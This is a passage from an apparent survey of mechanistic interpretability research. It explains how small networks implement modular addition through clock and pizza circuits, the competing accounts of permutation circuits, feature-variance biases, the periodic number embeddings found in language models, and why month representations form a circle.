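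This led to an account of the whole computation. For one frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The embedding represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points using the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

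The output layer scores each candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score equals cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*). It reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, which is when *c* is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to check whether *a* + *b* has reached *p*, because a cosine repeats after a full turn.

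A case with *p* = 5 is small enough to do by hand. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. Their sum is 7, so the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 72°, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. The coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Putting them into the first two identities gives (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point at 144°, the place of 2 on the circle. The scores of the five candidates are:

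| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both frequencies give the right answer the highest score, but they give different wrong answers the next-highest scores. Adding them raises the right answer's lead over its nearest rival from 0.69 to 2.5. One frequency is enough when *p* is 5, but when *p* is 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so a network that relied on one frequency could barely distinguish them.

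Several measurements support this account. The formula, with one weight fitted for each of the five frequencies, explains 95% of the variance in the model's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the model's scores with the formula's, the error on the test pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

The waves are clearly related to the task, since a circle is a good way to represent numbers that wrap around. A stricter test is to change the task, for example to modular multiplication, and see whether the circuit changes accordingly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the embeddings of networks trained to multiply also consist of a few clean waves, once the numbers are put in the order of their logarithms. Researchers had earlier found all frequencies in use, which suggested a different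 and messier algorithm, but the paper attributes that result to the way they analysed the networks. Logarithms help because they turn multiplication into addition, and this works in modular arithmetic too. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so the logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2. Adding these gives 5, which is 1 on a cycle of length four, so 3 times 4 is 2 to the power 1, or 2. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

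The new task produced the change expected from its structure, but an analyst who kept using *S*, the measurement that had worked for addition, would have concluded that it had not.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Modular addition does not appear to require the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, since a network with a slightly different design can learn another one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers with *p* = 59. The first was a standard transformer and used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. In the second, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted all positions equally. This network also reached perfect accuracy, and its embeddings also formed circles, but they concluded that it used a previously undescribed algorithm, which they call the pizza.

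The clock multiplies quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. Attention can do this, since it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. A network with fixed attention can only average the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

½(**E**ₐ + **E**_b) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

where **E**ₐ and **E**_b are the points for *a* and *b*. It lies inside the circle, in a direction given by half the sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the plane divides into slices, one opposite pair for each answer. To find the slice, the network has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for ordinary neurons. A neuron of this kind passes on positive inputs and turns negative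 ones into zero, so two of them with opposite signs add up to an absolute value.

The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks the scores of all candidates alike, so the right answer still leads, but by less when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. With *p* = 5, three pairs whose answer is 2 receive these scores for it:

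| Pair | clock, any *k* | pizza, *k* = 1 | pizza, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

A pair that is far apart on one circle is closer together on another, so a network that uses several circles can avoid mistakes it would make with only one. Zhong and colleagues saw this in the fixed-attention network, which got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three. The standard network got all of them right with three.

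"The Clock and the Pizza" turns the difference in scores into a measure called distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b* to how much it varies overall. A value near 0 means the distance between the inputs accounts for almost all the variation, as in the pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means it accounts for almost none. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

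Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different blends of uniform and normal attention, set by a parameter α that ran from 0 (uniform) to 1 (normal). Networks with low α learned the pizza algorithm and those with high α learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the ordinary neurons more than it helps attention.

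The data and objective were the same throughout, so the task cannot determine whether a network learns the clock or the pizza. By the reasoning set out at the start, that part of the circuit comes from *A*. Networks don't always learn circles either. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy met the criterion for circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The criterion is strict, so some of the rest may have been close to circular, but others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists this study among those supporting its claim that circular structure is a robust regularity of networks trained on modular addition.

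### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers argue that the difference between the algorithms is superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both algorithms to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number by using its remainders to narrow down the options. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

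According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar but less exact. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets. The right answer is the one that belongs to all of them. This needs few frequencies. If a network learns *m* of them at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, as long as

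*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.7, so six random frequencies are very likely to be enough. That is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues also trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the formula suggests. Again the architecture matters. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every frequency available, and adding a second layer or learned embeddings brings the number down sharply.

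On this view, the clock and the pizza implement the same procedure in different ways, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. That may be true, but more networks will fit a more abstract procedure, so we learn less about any one network from a good fit.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim, that the clock does not occur in practice. They describe the input to a first-layer neuron, before it cuts off negative values, as

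cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ_L) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + φ_R)

where *f* is the neuron's frequency and the two φ are shifts. Addition gives the same result in either order, so one might expect the two shifts to be equal. If they are, the neuron's input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the quantity a pizza works with. All neurons of that frequency together then trace out a flat disc. If the shifts differ, the neurons trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. In neither case do they trace out the circle that a clock should produce.

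To check this, they downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks and examined one group of neurons from each. In both groups, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the neurons formed a disc. They also trained at least 703 networks of four designs and recorded the input pair at which each neuron was most active. These pairs had nearly the same distribution in the clock and pizza designs. Only networks that received *a* and *b* in separate sets of inputs formed a torus.

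The two sides disagree partly about facts. In the account by Nanda and colleagues, most neurons already contain products of waves in *a* and waves in *b*, whereas McCracken and colleagues find simple sums in the first layer and products only later. The rest of the disagreement comes from examining different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. The same first step could lead to different final scores. The standard network's score of 0.85 also allows for a position between the two, since a perfect clock would not depend on distance at all.

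*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of networks trained on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, shows that the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in the other's ideal scores. An analyst who tried only one formula could therefore accept the wrong one. The 81% follows from the formulas, because the average of |cos| is 2/π, the average of cos² is ½, and (2/π)² ÷ ½ is about 0.81. The trained networks had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, which by Zhong and colleagues' measure makes them clearer clocks than the original example. Adding the pizza's terms to the clock's also explained almost nothing more. But the torus networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues were also about equally active whatever the distance, so scores of this kind don't prove that a network adds angles in the way Nanda and colleagues described.

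Most of these researchers agree that networks trained on modular addition tend to use waves and combine several frequencies, and that the task's cyclic structure explains both. They still disagree about what happens between the embedding and the output, even though the network has only one layer and the task is simple.

### The same networks, read differently

The dispute over permutations is sharper, because the researchers on both sides trained networks in the same way. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and five items can be rearranged in 120 ways. Carrying out one permutation after another gives a third, which the network has to identify. Permutations combined this way form what mathematicians call a group, as do numbers under modular addition, but the order in which permutations are combined can change the result, while the order of addition cannot.

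Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for every finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*g*) to each element *g* so that multiplying the matrices does the same as combining the elements. The network supposedly looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate *c* by

trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹)

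where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, since *abc*⁻¹ then changes nothing. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the clock is a special case.

The evidence was similar to that for addition. In a network trained on permutations of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of these two representations, and removing what would be noise under the algorithm did not hurt performance.

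Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six, and found that individual neurons respond to where single items end up. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case in which the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

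Suppose a neuron detects whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. The permutation that acts first moves item 1 to an intermediate place, and the one that acts second moves an item from some place to place 5. The combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5 only if these two places are the same. The network gives each of the five places a different code from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. One input to the neuron is the code of the place from which the second permutation moves an item to place 5, and the other is the negative of the code of the place where the first permutation moved item 1. The inputs cancel only when the places match. There are 25 pairs of item and destination, and knowing which pairs hold identifies any permutation. The set of all permutations that move a given item to a given place is an example of a coset, the term in the paper's title.

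The two algorithms are hard to tell apart by their outputs. For the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found, the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) equals the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. A network can therefore produce scores that match the trace by counting these agreements, without computing any representation matrices. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the rest.

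The two accounts do make some different predictions. If a neuron only signals whether its inputs cancel, the cut-off is a handicap because it discards every negative sum. Replacing the cut-off with an absolute value should then help the network, even though it was not trained with one. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. Averaged over the 128 networks, the replacement kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons made no difference, while reversing only one brought accuracy down to zero.

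Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think both groups overlooked that the matrices, though present in a sense, only rearrange a small fixed set of vectors. For permutations of five items, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron's weights are built from two of these vectors. This explains why the neuron's values fall into a few discrete levels, as Stander and colleagues saw, and why the representations of Chughtai and colleagues fit.

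Wu and colleagues also propose a way to grade an explanation. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than running all 14,400 pairs of permutations through it. Their explanation gave a proof that was three times as fast as running every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, so the explanation is incomplete. They obtained no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines theoretically whether training leads networks to the basic representations of arbitrary finite groups.

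Retraining could not have resolved this disagreement as long as everyone measured the same things. The researchers had the same *D*, *L* and *A*, could run every possible input, and could draw on centuries of mathematics about the task. Controlling training rules out competing explanations of where a circuit came from, but it does not establish what the circuit is. In this case, two serious accounts of the circuit survived until somebody found an intervention for which they implied different results. Stander and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

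### Deriving the shape of the internal states in advance

In most of these studies, researchers examined the network first and worked out the algorithm afterwards. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) first calculated from the data-generating process what a network's internal states should look like, including their geometry, and then trained a transformer to check this prediction.

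The data comes from a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens predicts best by keeping a probability for each state and updating it with Bayes' rule after every token. Suppose a machine has two states and emits the token A with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. An observer who starts at 50:50 and sees an A should move to 80:20. If the machine then switches state with probability 0.1, the observer's belief about the next step is 74:26. A perfect predictor needs these beliefs or something equivalent.

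With three states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an observer can reach through all possible sequences of tokens often form a fractal. Shai and colleagues computed this fractal for a process called Mess3. They recorded the states of a trained transformer's residual stream (the running list of numbers at each position) and searched for a projection onto a plane that reproduces the fractal. The one they found closely resembled the prediction. Prediction error was lower when this geometry was present.

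This is the strictest form of the design, because the prediction comes from *D* alone and a fractal is unlikely to be matched by chance. The design also gives a prediction for *D′*, since a network trained on a different process, with a different set of beliefs, should have a different pattern inside. However, a linear projection is a kind of probe, so it cannot show whether the network uses the beliefs in this form. Beliefs also depend heavily on the last few tokens, so part of the pattern might appear in any network that keeps a record of those tokens. Comparing the trained network with a random one is therefore as important here as it is for sparse autoencoders.

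### The smallest circuit for choosing a name

The same approach works for language tasks, such as choosing between Anna and Paul in indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, including heads that copy the right name and heads that suppress the repeated name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, between the conflicting figures from Xu and from Mueller and colleagues.

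Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, asked how much circuitry indirect object identification needs. He reduced the sentences to their names. The model sees two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and has to produce the name that appeared only once. Six names give 60 such sequences. He trained transformers on them with attention heads but no MLP layers, and with internal vectors of eight numbers.

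A single head in a single layer failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Arithmetic shows why, at least if the head treats all names alike. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be its attention to the first name, the second name and the repeat, and suppose that attending to a name raises that name's score. If the first name is the answer, the second one is repeated, so the head needs *x* > *y* + *z*. If the second name is the answer, it needs *y* > *x* + *z*. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2*z*, which is impossible. If attending to a name lowers its score instead, the repeated name scores lowest, but the four names that are not in the prompt score highest.

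Two heads got every sequence right, and they divided the work in the way this arithmetic suggests. The output of one head is roughly the sum of the vectors for the two names, and that of the other is roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, the wrong name cancels:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

Adhikari notes that the division is not perfectly clean. He also trained a model with one head in each of two layers. It performed similarly but used a different mechanism, in which the later head relies on the earlier head's output. When he removed the earlier head's contribution to the later head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 points.

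The comparison with GPT-2 small suggests that any solution to the task has to favour the names in the prompt over other words and suppress the name that occurs twice. The larger circuit does this with its copying and suppressing heads, and the smaller one with its sum and difference. The comparison also shows that a model can do the bare task without 26 heads, seven classes of head or a second layer.

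The origin of the large circuit's other parts is less clear. Adhikari suspects that training on many tasks at once makes circuits in general models more complex than they need to be. That is plausible, but natural sentences also require more of a model than his sequences do. GPT-2 small has to identify which words are names, handle many sentence structures, and detect that a name is due at all. The two models also differ in objective, architecture and size, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Adding the missing features to the toy task one at a time, and checking which new heads appear, would be more informative.

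Another limit is that every training batch contained all 60 sequences, which left none to test the model on. Nanda and colleagues could rule out a memorised table because their network correctly answered thousands of sums it had never seen. The tidy roles of the heads in Adhikari's network suggest that it learned the rule, but its perfect accuracy is not evidence that it did.

### Features that matter equally but look unequal

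All of these studies infer what a network computes from what stands out in its internal states, such as a strong frequency, a disc or a two-dimensional pattern. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this inference by training networks on known tasks. Each network had to compute several features of the same input, and the objective required all of them. In one case, one feature was easy to read off the input, while a harder one was nonlinear and most naturally involved first adding up four binary values.

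Even after a network had learned all the features, they accounted for very unequal shares of the variance in its internal states. The shares depended on how complex a feature was, how early the network had learned it, how common it was in the data, and where it came in the output. Suppose one feature moves the internal state by 10 units in either direction and another moves it by 1 unit. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so the first accounts for about 99% of the variance and the second for about 1%. A researcher who keeps only the dimensions with the most variance will see the first feature and discard the second as noise, even though later layers can read both without error.

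The order of learning explains part of the bias, but not all of it. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the gap between the easy and the hard feature shrinks when the network learns the hard one first. Another possible reason is that all natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent in this way.

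In a controlled training experiment, a feature can therefore become more or less prominent without a change in what the network computes. If *D′* makes a feature rarer, its share of the internal states may shrink even though the network still computes it perfectly. An experimenter whose *S* measures variance would report that the circuit had weakened. To check this, the experimenter would also have to test whether the network still gets the feature right and what happens when the smaller signal is removed.

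## Language models retrained on altered text

Unlike modular addition, predicting ordinary text has no procedure that anyone can write down in advance, so nobody can derive the circuit a language model should have. An experimenter can still remove one regularity from a natural corpus, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and compare models trained on the original and altered versions.

Deleting sentences also shrinks the corpus, so the experimenter has to make up for the lost text or delete the same amount at random for a comparison model. Many kinds of sentence carry evidence of the same fact about the world, so a filter written for one kind will miss the others.

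### Periodic features in the vectors for numbers

Many language models give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and embedding. The model does not receive the individual digits, so nothing about the tokens for 137 and 147 indicates that both numbers end in 7. Yet the embeddings contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Small networks use similar waves to do modular addition, and researchers have found them in the addition circuits of large language models. Such waves may seem to show that a model has learned some arithmetic structure from reading text.

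Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested this conclusion by retraining. Their standard model is a transformer with about 300 million parameters, which they trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took two measurements on the embeddings. To look for waves, they computed for each frequency ν

*F*(ν) = (1/√*N*) × the sum, for *n* from 0 to *N* − 1, of *e*(*n*) × exp(−2π*i*ν*n*)

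where *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n*, and *N* is 1,000. A wave that repeats every *T* numbers has the frequency 1/*T*. The power at a frequency is the squared length of *F*(ν), and a Fourier spike is a frequency with clearly more power than its neighbours.

They also trained a linear probe to predict *n* mod *T*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*, from the embedding. Guessing is right once in *T* tries, so they corrected the probe's accuracy for it:

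κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

A probe with 55% accuracy for *T* = 10 has a κ of 0.45/0.9, or 50%. The value of κ is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe.

### Why a spike is necessary but not sufficient

The remainder after division by *T* sorts the numbers into *T* classes, such as even and odd for *T* = 2. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T* and so on, up to (*T* − 1)/*T*, equals *N* times the variance between the average embeddings of the classes. If that power is zero, all classes have the same average, and a logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, cannot tell them apart. Some periodic power is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because the power does not depend on how widely each class spreads around its average.

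Their proof uses an artificial embedding with a single coordinate:

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*

Here *r* is the remainder of *n*, and *m* is the number of whole times that *T* goes into *n*. For *T* = 2 and *A* = 10, the first eight numbers land in these places:

| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| *B* = 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 24 | 34 | 36 | 46 |

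In both rows, the odd numbers average exactly 10 more than the even ones, so the power at period 2 is 200. This is a spike, because the power at the neighbouring frequency, 3/8, is below 85. A cut-off at 5 separates odd from even perfectly when *B* is 1, but when *B* is 12, odd and even numbers alternate along the line and no cut-off gets more than five of the eight right. With a thousand numbers, the best cut-off would get 50.1% right.

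The probe depends on the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, which cannot be determined from the spectrum alone. In the example, this ratio is 20 when *B* is 1 and about 0.14 when *B* is 12.

The proof that power is necessary applies to probes that use class averages, such as a fitted logistic regression. A cut-off chosen by hand can sometimes do better. If the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both classes average 0, yet a cut-off at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. This exception hardly matters for the experiments, because the spikes were always present and the question was whether a probe could also read the remainders.

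### Removing the regularities one at a time

Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and its optimiser fixed and changed what the model could learn about numbers from the text.

| Change | What the model loses | κ for *n* mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 85.4% |
| at most 8 numbers in view | some contact between numbers | 77.2% |
| at most 2 numbers in view | most contact between numbers | 53.0% |
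| 1 number in view | all contact between numbers | 45.0% |
| context of 64 tokens | distant text | 72.0% |
| context of 8 tokens | all but a short phrase | 51.7% |
| context of 4 tokens | all but a few words | 47.4% |
| context of 2 tokens | all but the neighbouring token | 40.6% |
| numbers swapped between texts | the link between a number and its text | 28.8% |
| numbers resampled at random | all but each number's frequency | about 0% |

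Isolating numbers and shortening the context leave the text unchanged. To isolate numbers, Fu and colleagues cut each sequence halfway between neighboring numbers and prevented the model from attending across a cut. To shorten the context, they split each sequence of 1,024 tokens into independent windows. This kept the number of tokens per training step the same, which avoids the confound that Aoyama and colleagues found when they varied the context length for induction heads.

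The other two changes alter the text. For the swap, Fu and colleagues kept every word in place and replaced the numbers in a sequence with a run of numbers from other documents. The new numbers still follow one another realistically but are unrelated to the words around them. For the resampling, they replaced every number with an independent random draw, weighted by how often each number appears in the original corpus.

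The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change almost unaltered. After resampling, the surrounding text contains no information about which number will appear, so the model can learn only how common each number is. This is enough to produce the spikes, since the number frequencies in the corpus have spikes at the same periods, presumably because people prefer round numbers. A probe on these frequencies stays at chance, as does one on the embeddings of the model trained on resampled text.

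In this setting, an incidental statistic of the data can produce a spike, but remainders are readable only if the numbers co-occur with words or with one another in an orderly way. An analyst who used the height of the spikes as *S*, the measured property of the circuit, would have seen no effect in any of these experiments. The results show that number frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, but not that they are the only source in ordinary training, because none of the changes made all numbers equally common.

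More than one regularity accounts for the readable remainders. The model trained on segments with only one number each still reached 45.0%, well above the 28.8% of the model trained on swapped numbers, which suggests that the words around a number are more informative than the numbers near it. Nearby numbers also help, since the score rises to 77.2% when a segment can contain up to eight. Part of that rise may come from longer context, though, because in text full of numbers, a segment with only one is just a few words long.

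The model also seems to have learned less about numbers than arithmetic requires. Remainders for 2, 5 and 10 depend only on a number's last digit, and those probes reached 96.1%, 63.5% and 85.4%. The remainder for 4 depends on the last two digits, and its probe reached 34.9%. Remainders for 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit, and their probes stayed near chance. This fits a model that has mainly learned which numbers end in the same digits. Larger models have learned more. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the probes reached 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9.

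The score for 5 is lower than the score for 10, although a number's remainder when divided by 10 determines its remainder when divided by 5. The gap therefore reflects the layout of the embeddings rather than missing information. To predict the remainder for 5, a linear probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 in the same class, and these may lie on opposite sides of a circle.

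Fu and colleagues measured embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, rather than a circuit. A model may not use a property that can be read from its representations, as Ravichander and colleagues showed for verb tense. Some evidence that the geometry matters here comes from further training on addition problems with six and nine digits, where the original model learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling removed everything a model could learn about numbers from the text except their frequency, so the missing geometry may not be why learning was slower.

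Fu and colleagues present their results as a warning against inferring modular structure from spectra, and they cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition as an example of the mistake. That seems unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies from their network and measured the damage. The warning applies better to studies that examine only the spectrum.

### The same text in different networks

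Fu and colleagues next compared the transformer with an LSTM on the same text. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its embeddings had even more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but its probes stayed at chance for every remainder. Along the most favourable direction, its ratio of variance between classes to variance within them was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM is the case of a trained network with a large *B*.

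The LSTM's size probably doesn't explain its failure, although it had about half as many parameters outside the embeddings as the transformer. Reducing it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, whereas adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 85% for *T* = 2 and 39% for *T* = 10. Recurrence itself doesn't explain the failure either, since two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did nearly as well as the transformer.

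The optimiser also mattered. Fu and colleagues used AdamW, a standard choice, and Muon, a newer method.

| κ for *n* mod 10 | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

The spectra were nearly the same in all six models. Muon was better for two designs and slightly worse for the third, so neither optimiser has a general advantage. In the notation *T*(*D*, *L*, *A*, *s*), the readable remainders depend on both *D* and *A*. The co-occurrence of numbers with words makes them possible, but a network might not use it.

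### Models that learn only addition

A network can also learn such features without text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on sums, with two seeds for each optimiser. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the embeddings had spikes at the usual periods, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect under both optimisers. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, the probes stayed near chance and the spectra differed between runs. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that could add numbers it had not been trained on.

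Fu and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. The sum 457,812 + 268,345 = 726,157 takes two output tokens. To produce the last one, the model has to add 812 and 345, which makes 1,157, and drop the thousand to get 157. For the other, it adds 457 and 268 and the carried 1. In general, each output token is

*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

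so long addition contains modular addition, although nobody asked for it. With sums below 1,000, nothing ever wraps around, and the network is free to represent the numbers in some other way.

Comparing short sums with long ones changes more than the tokenizer, since only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum below 1,000. Fu and colleagues therefore compared two tokenizers on the same task, six-digit addition. The spikes and the readable remainders appeared with three digits per token, but not with a tokenizer that gave most six-digit numbers a single token. This comparison is not perfectly controlled either, because the second tokenizer needs up to a thousand times as many number tokens, so each one appears much less often in training.

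Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. In base 10, models learned the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 those for 3, 5 and 15. The features followed the structure of the task, which is strong evidence that the task shaped them. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation, which is a conjecture, is that 10 and 15 are each the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so the task splits into two independent smaller ones, while 16 can't be factored this way. But odd plus odd is still even in base 16, and it isn't clear why the model did not learn at least that rule.

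The addition models learn much the same embeddings as the language models, but from a different training signal. Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution, after the separate origins of the eye in vertebrates and squid. Someone who studies only a finished model therefore cannot tell, even from near-perfect probes, which training signal produced the features.

### The circle of months

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words *i* and *j*, let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that the two occur together in a short stretch of text, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. Their normalised co-occurrence is

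*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

It is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict, negative for words that appear together less often, and zero for unrelated words. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec learn only from such word pairs. Earlier work showed that their vectors are, to a good approximation, the leading eigenvectors of the table *M*, which are the patterns that account for most of the table.

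The derivation needs one assumption, that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February should occur together about as often as July and August. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose that *M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
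| spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the same pattern back, 1.4 times as large. Apart from a constant that shifts all seasons equally, these are the two strongest patterns. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a strength of only 0.2 and adds a ripple to the circle. With twelve months, the patterns are sines and cosines of the time of year, and the slowest wave is the strongest.

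Karkada and colleagues found that the prediction agreed well with word embeddings from Wikipedia and with the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. For historical years, which do not wrap around, they derive an open, rippled curve in the same way.

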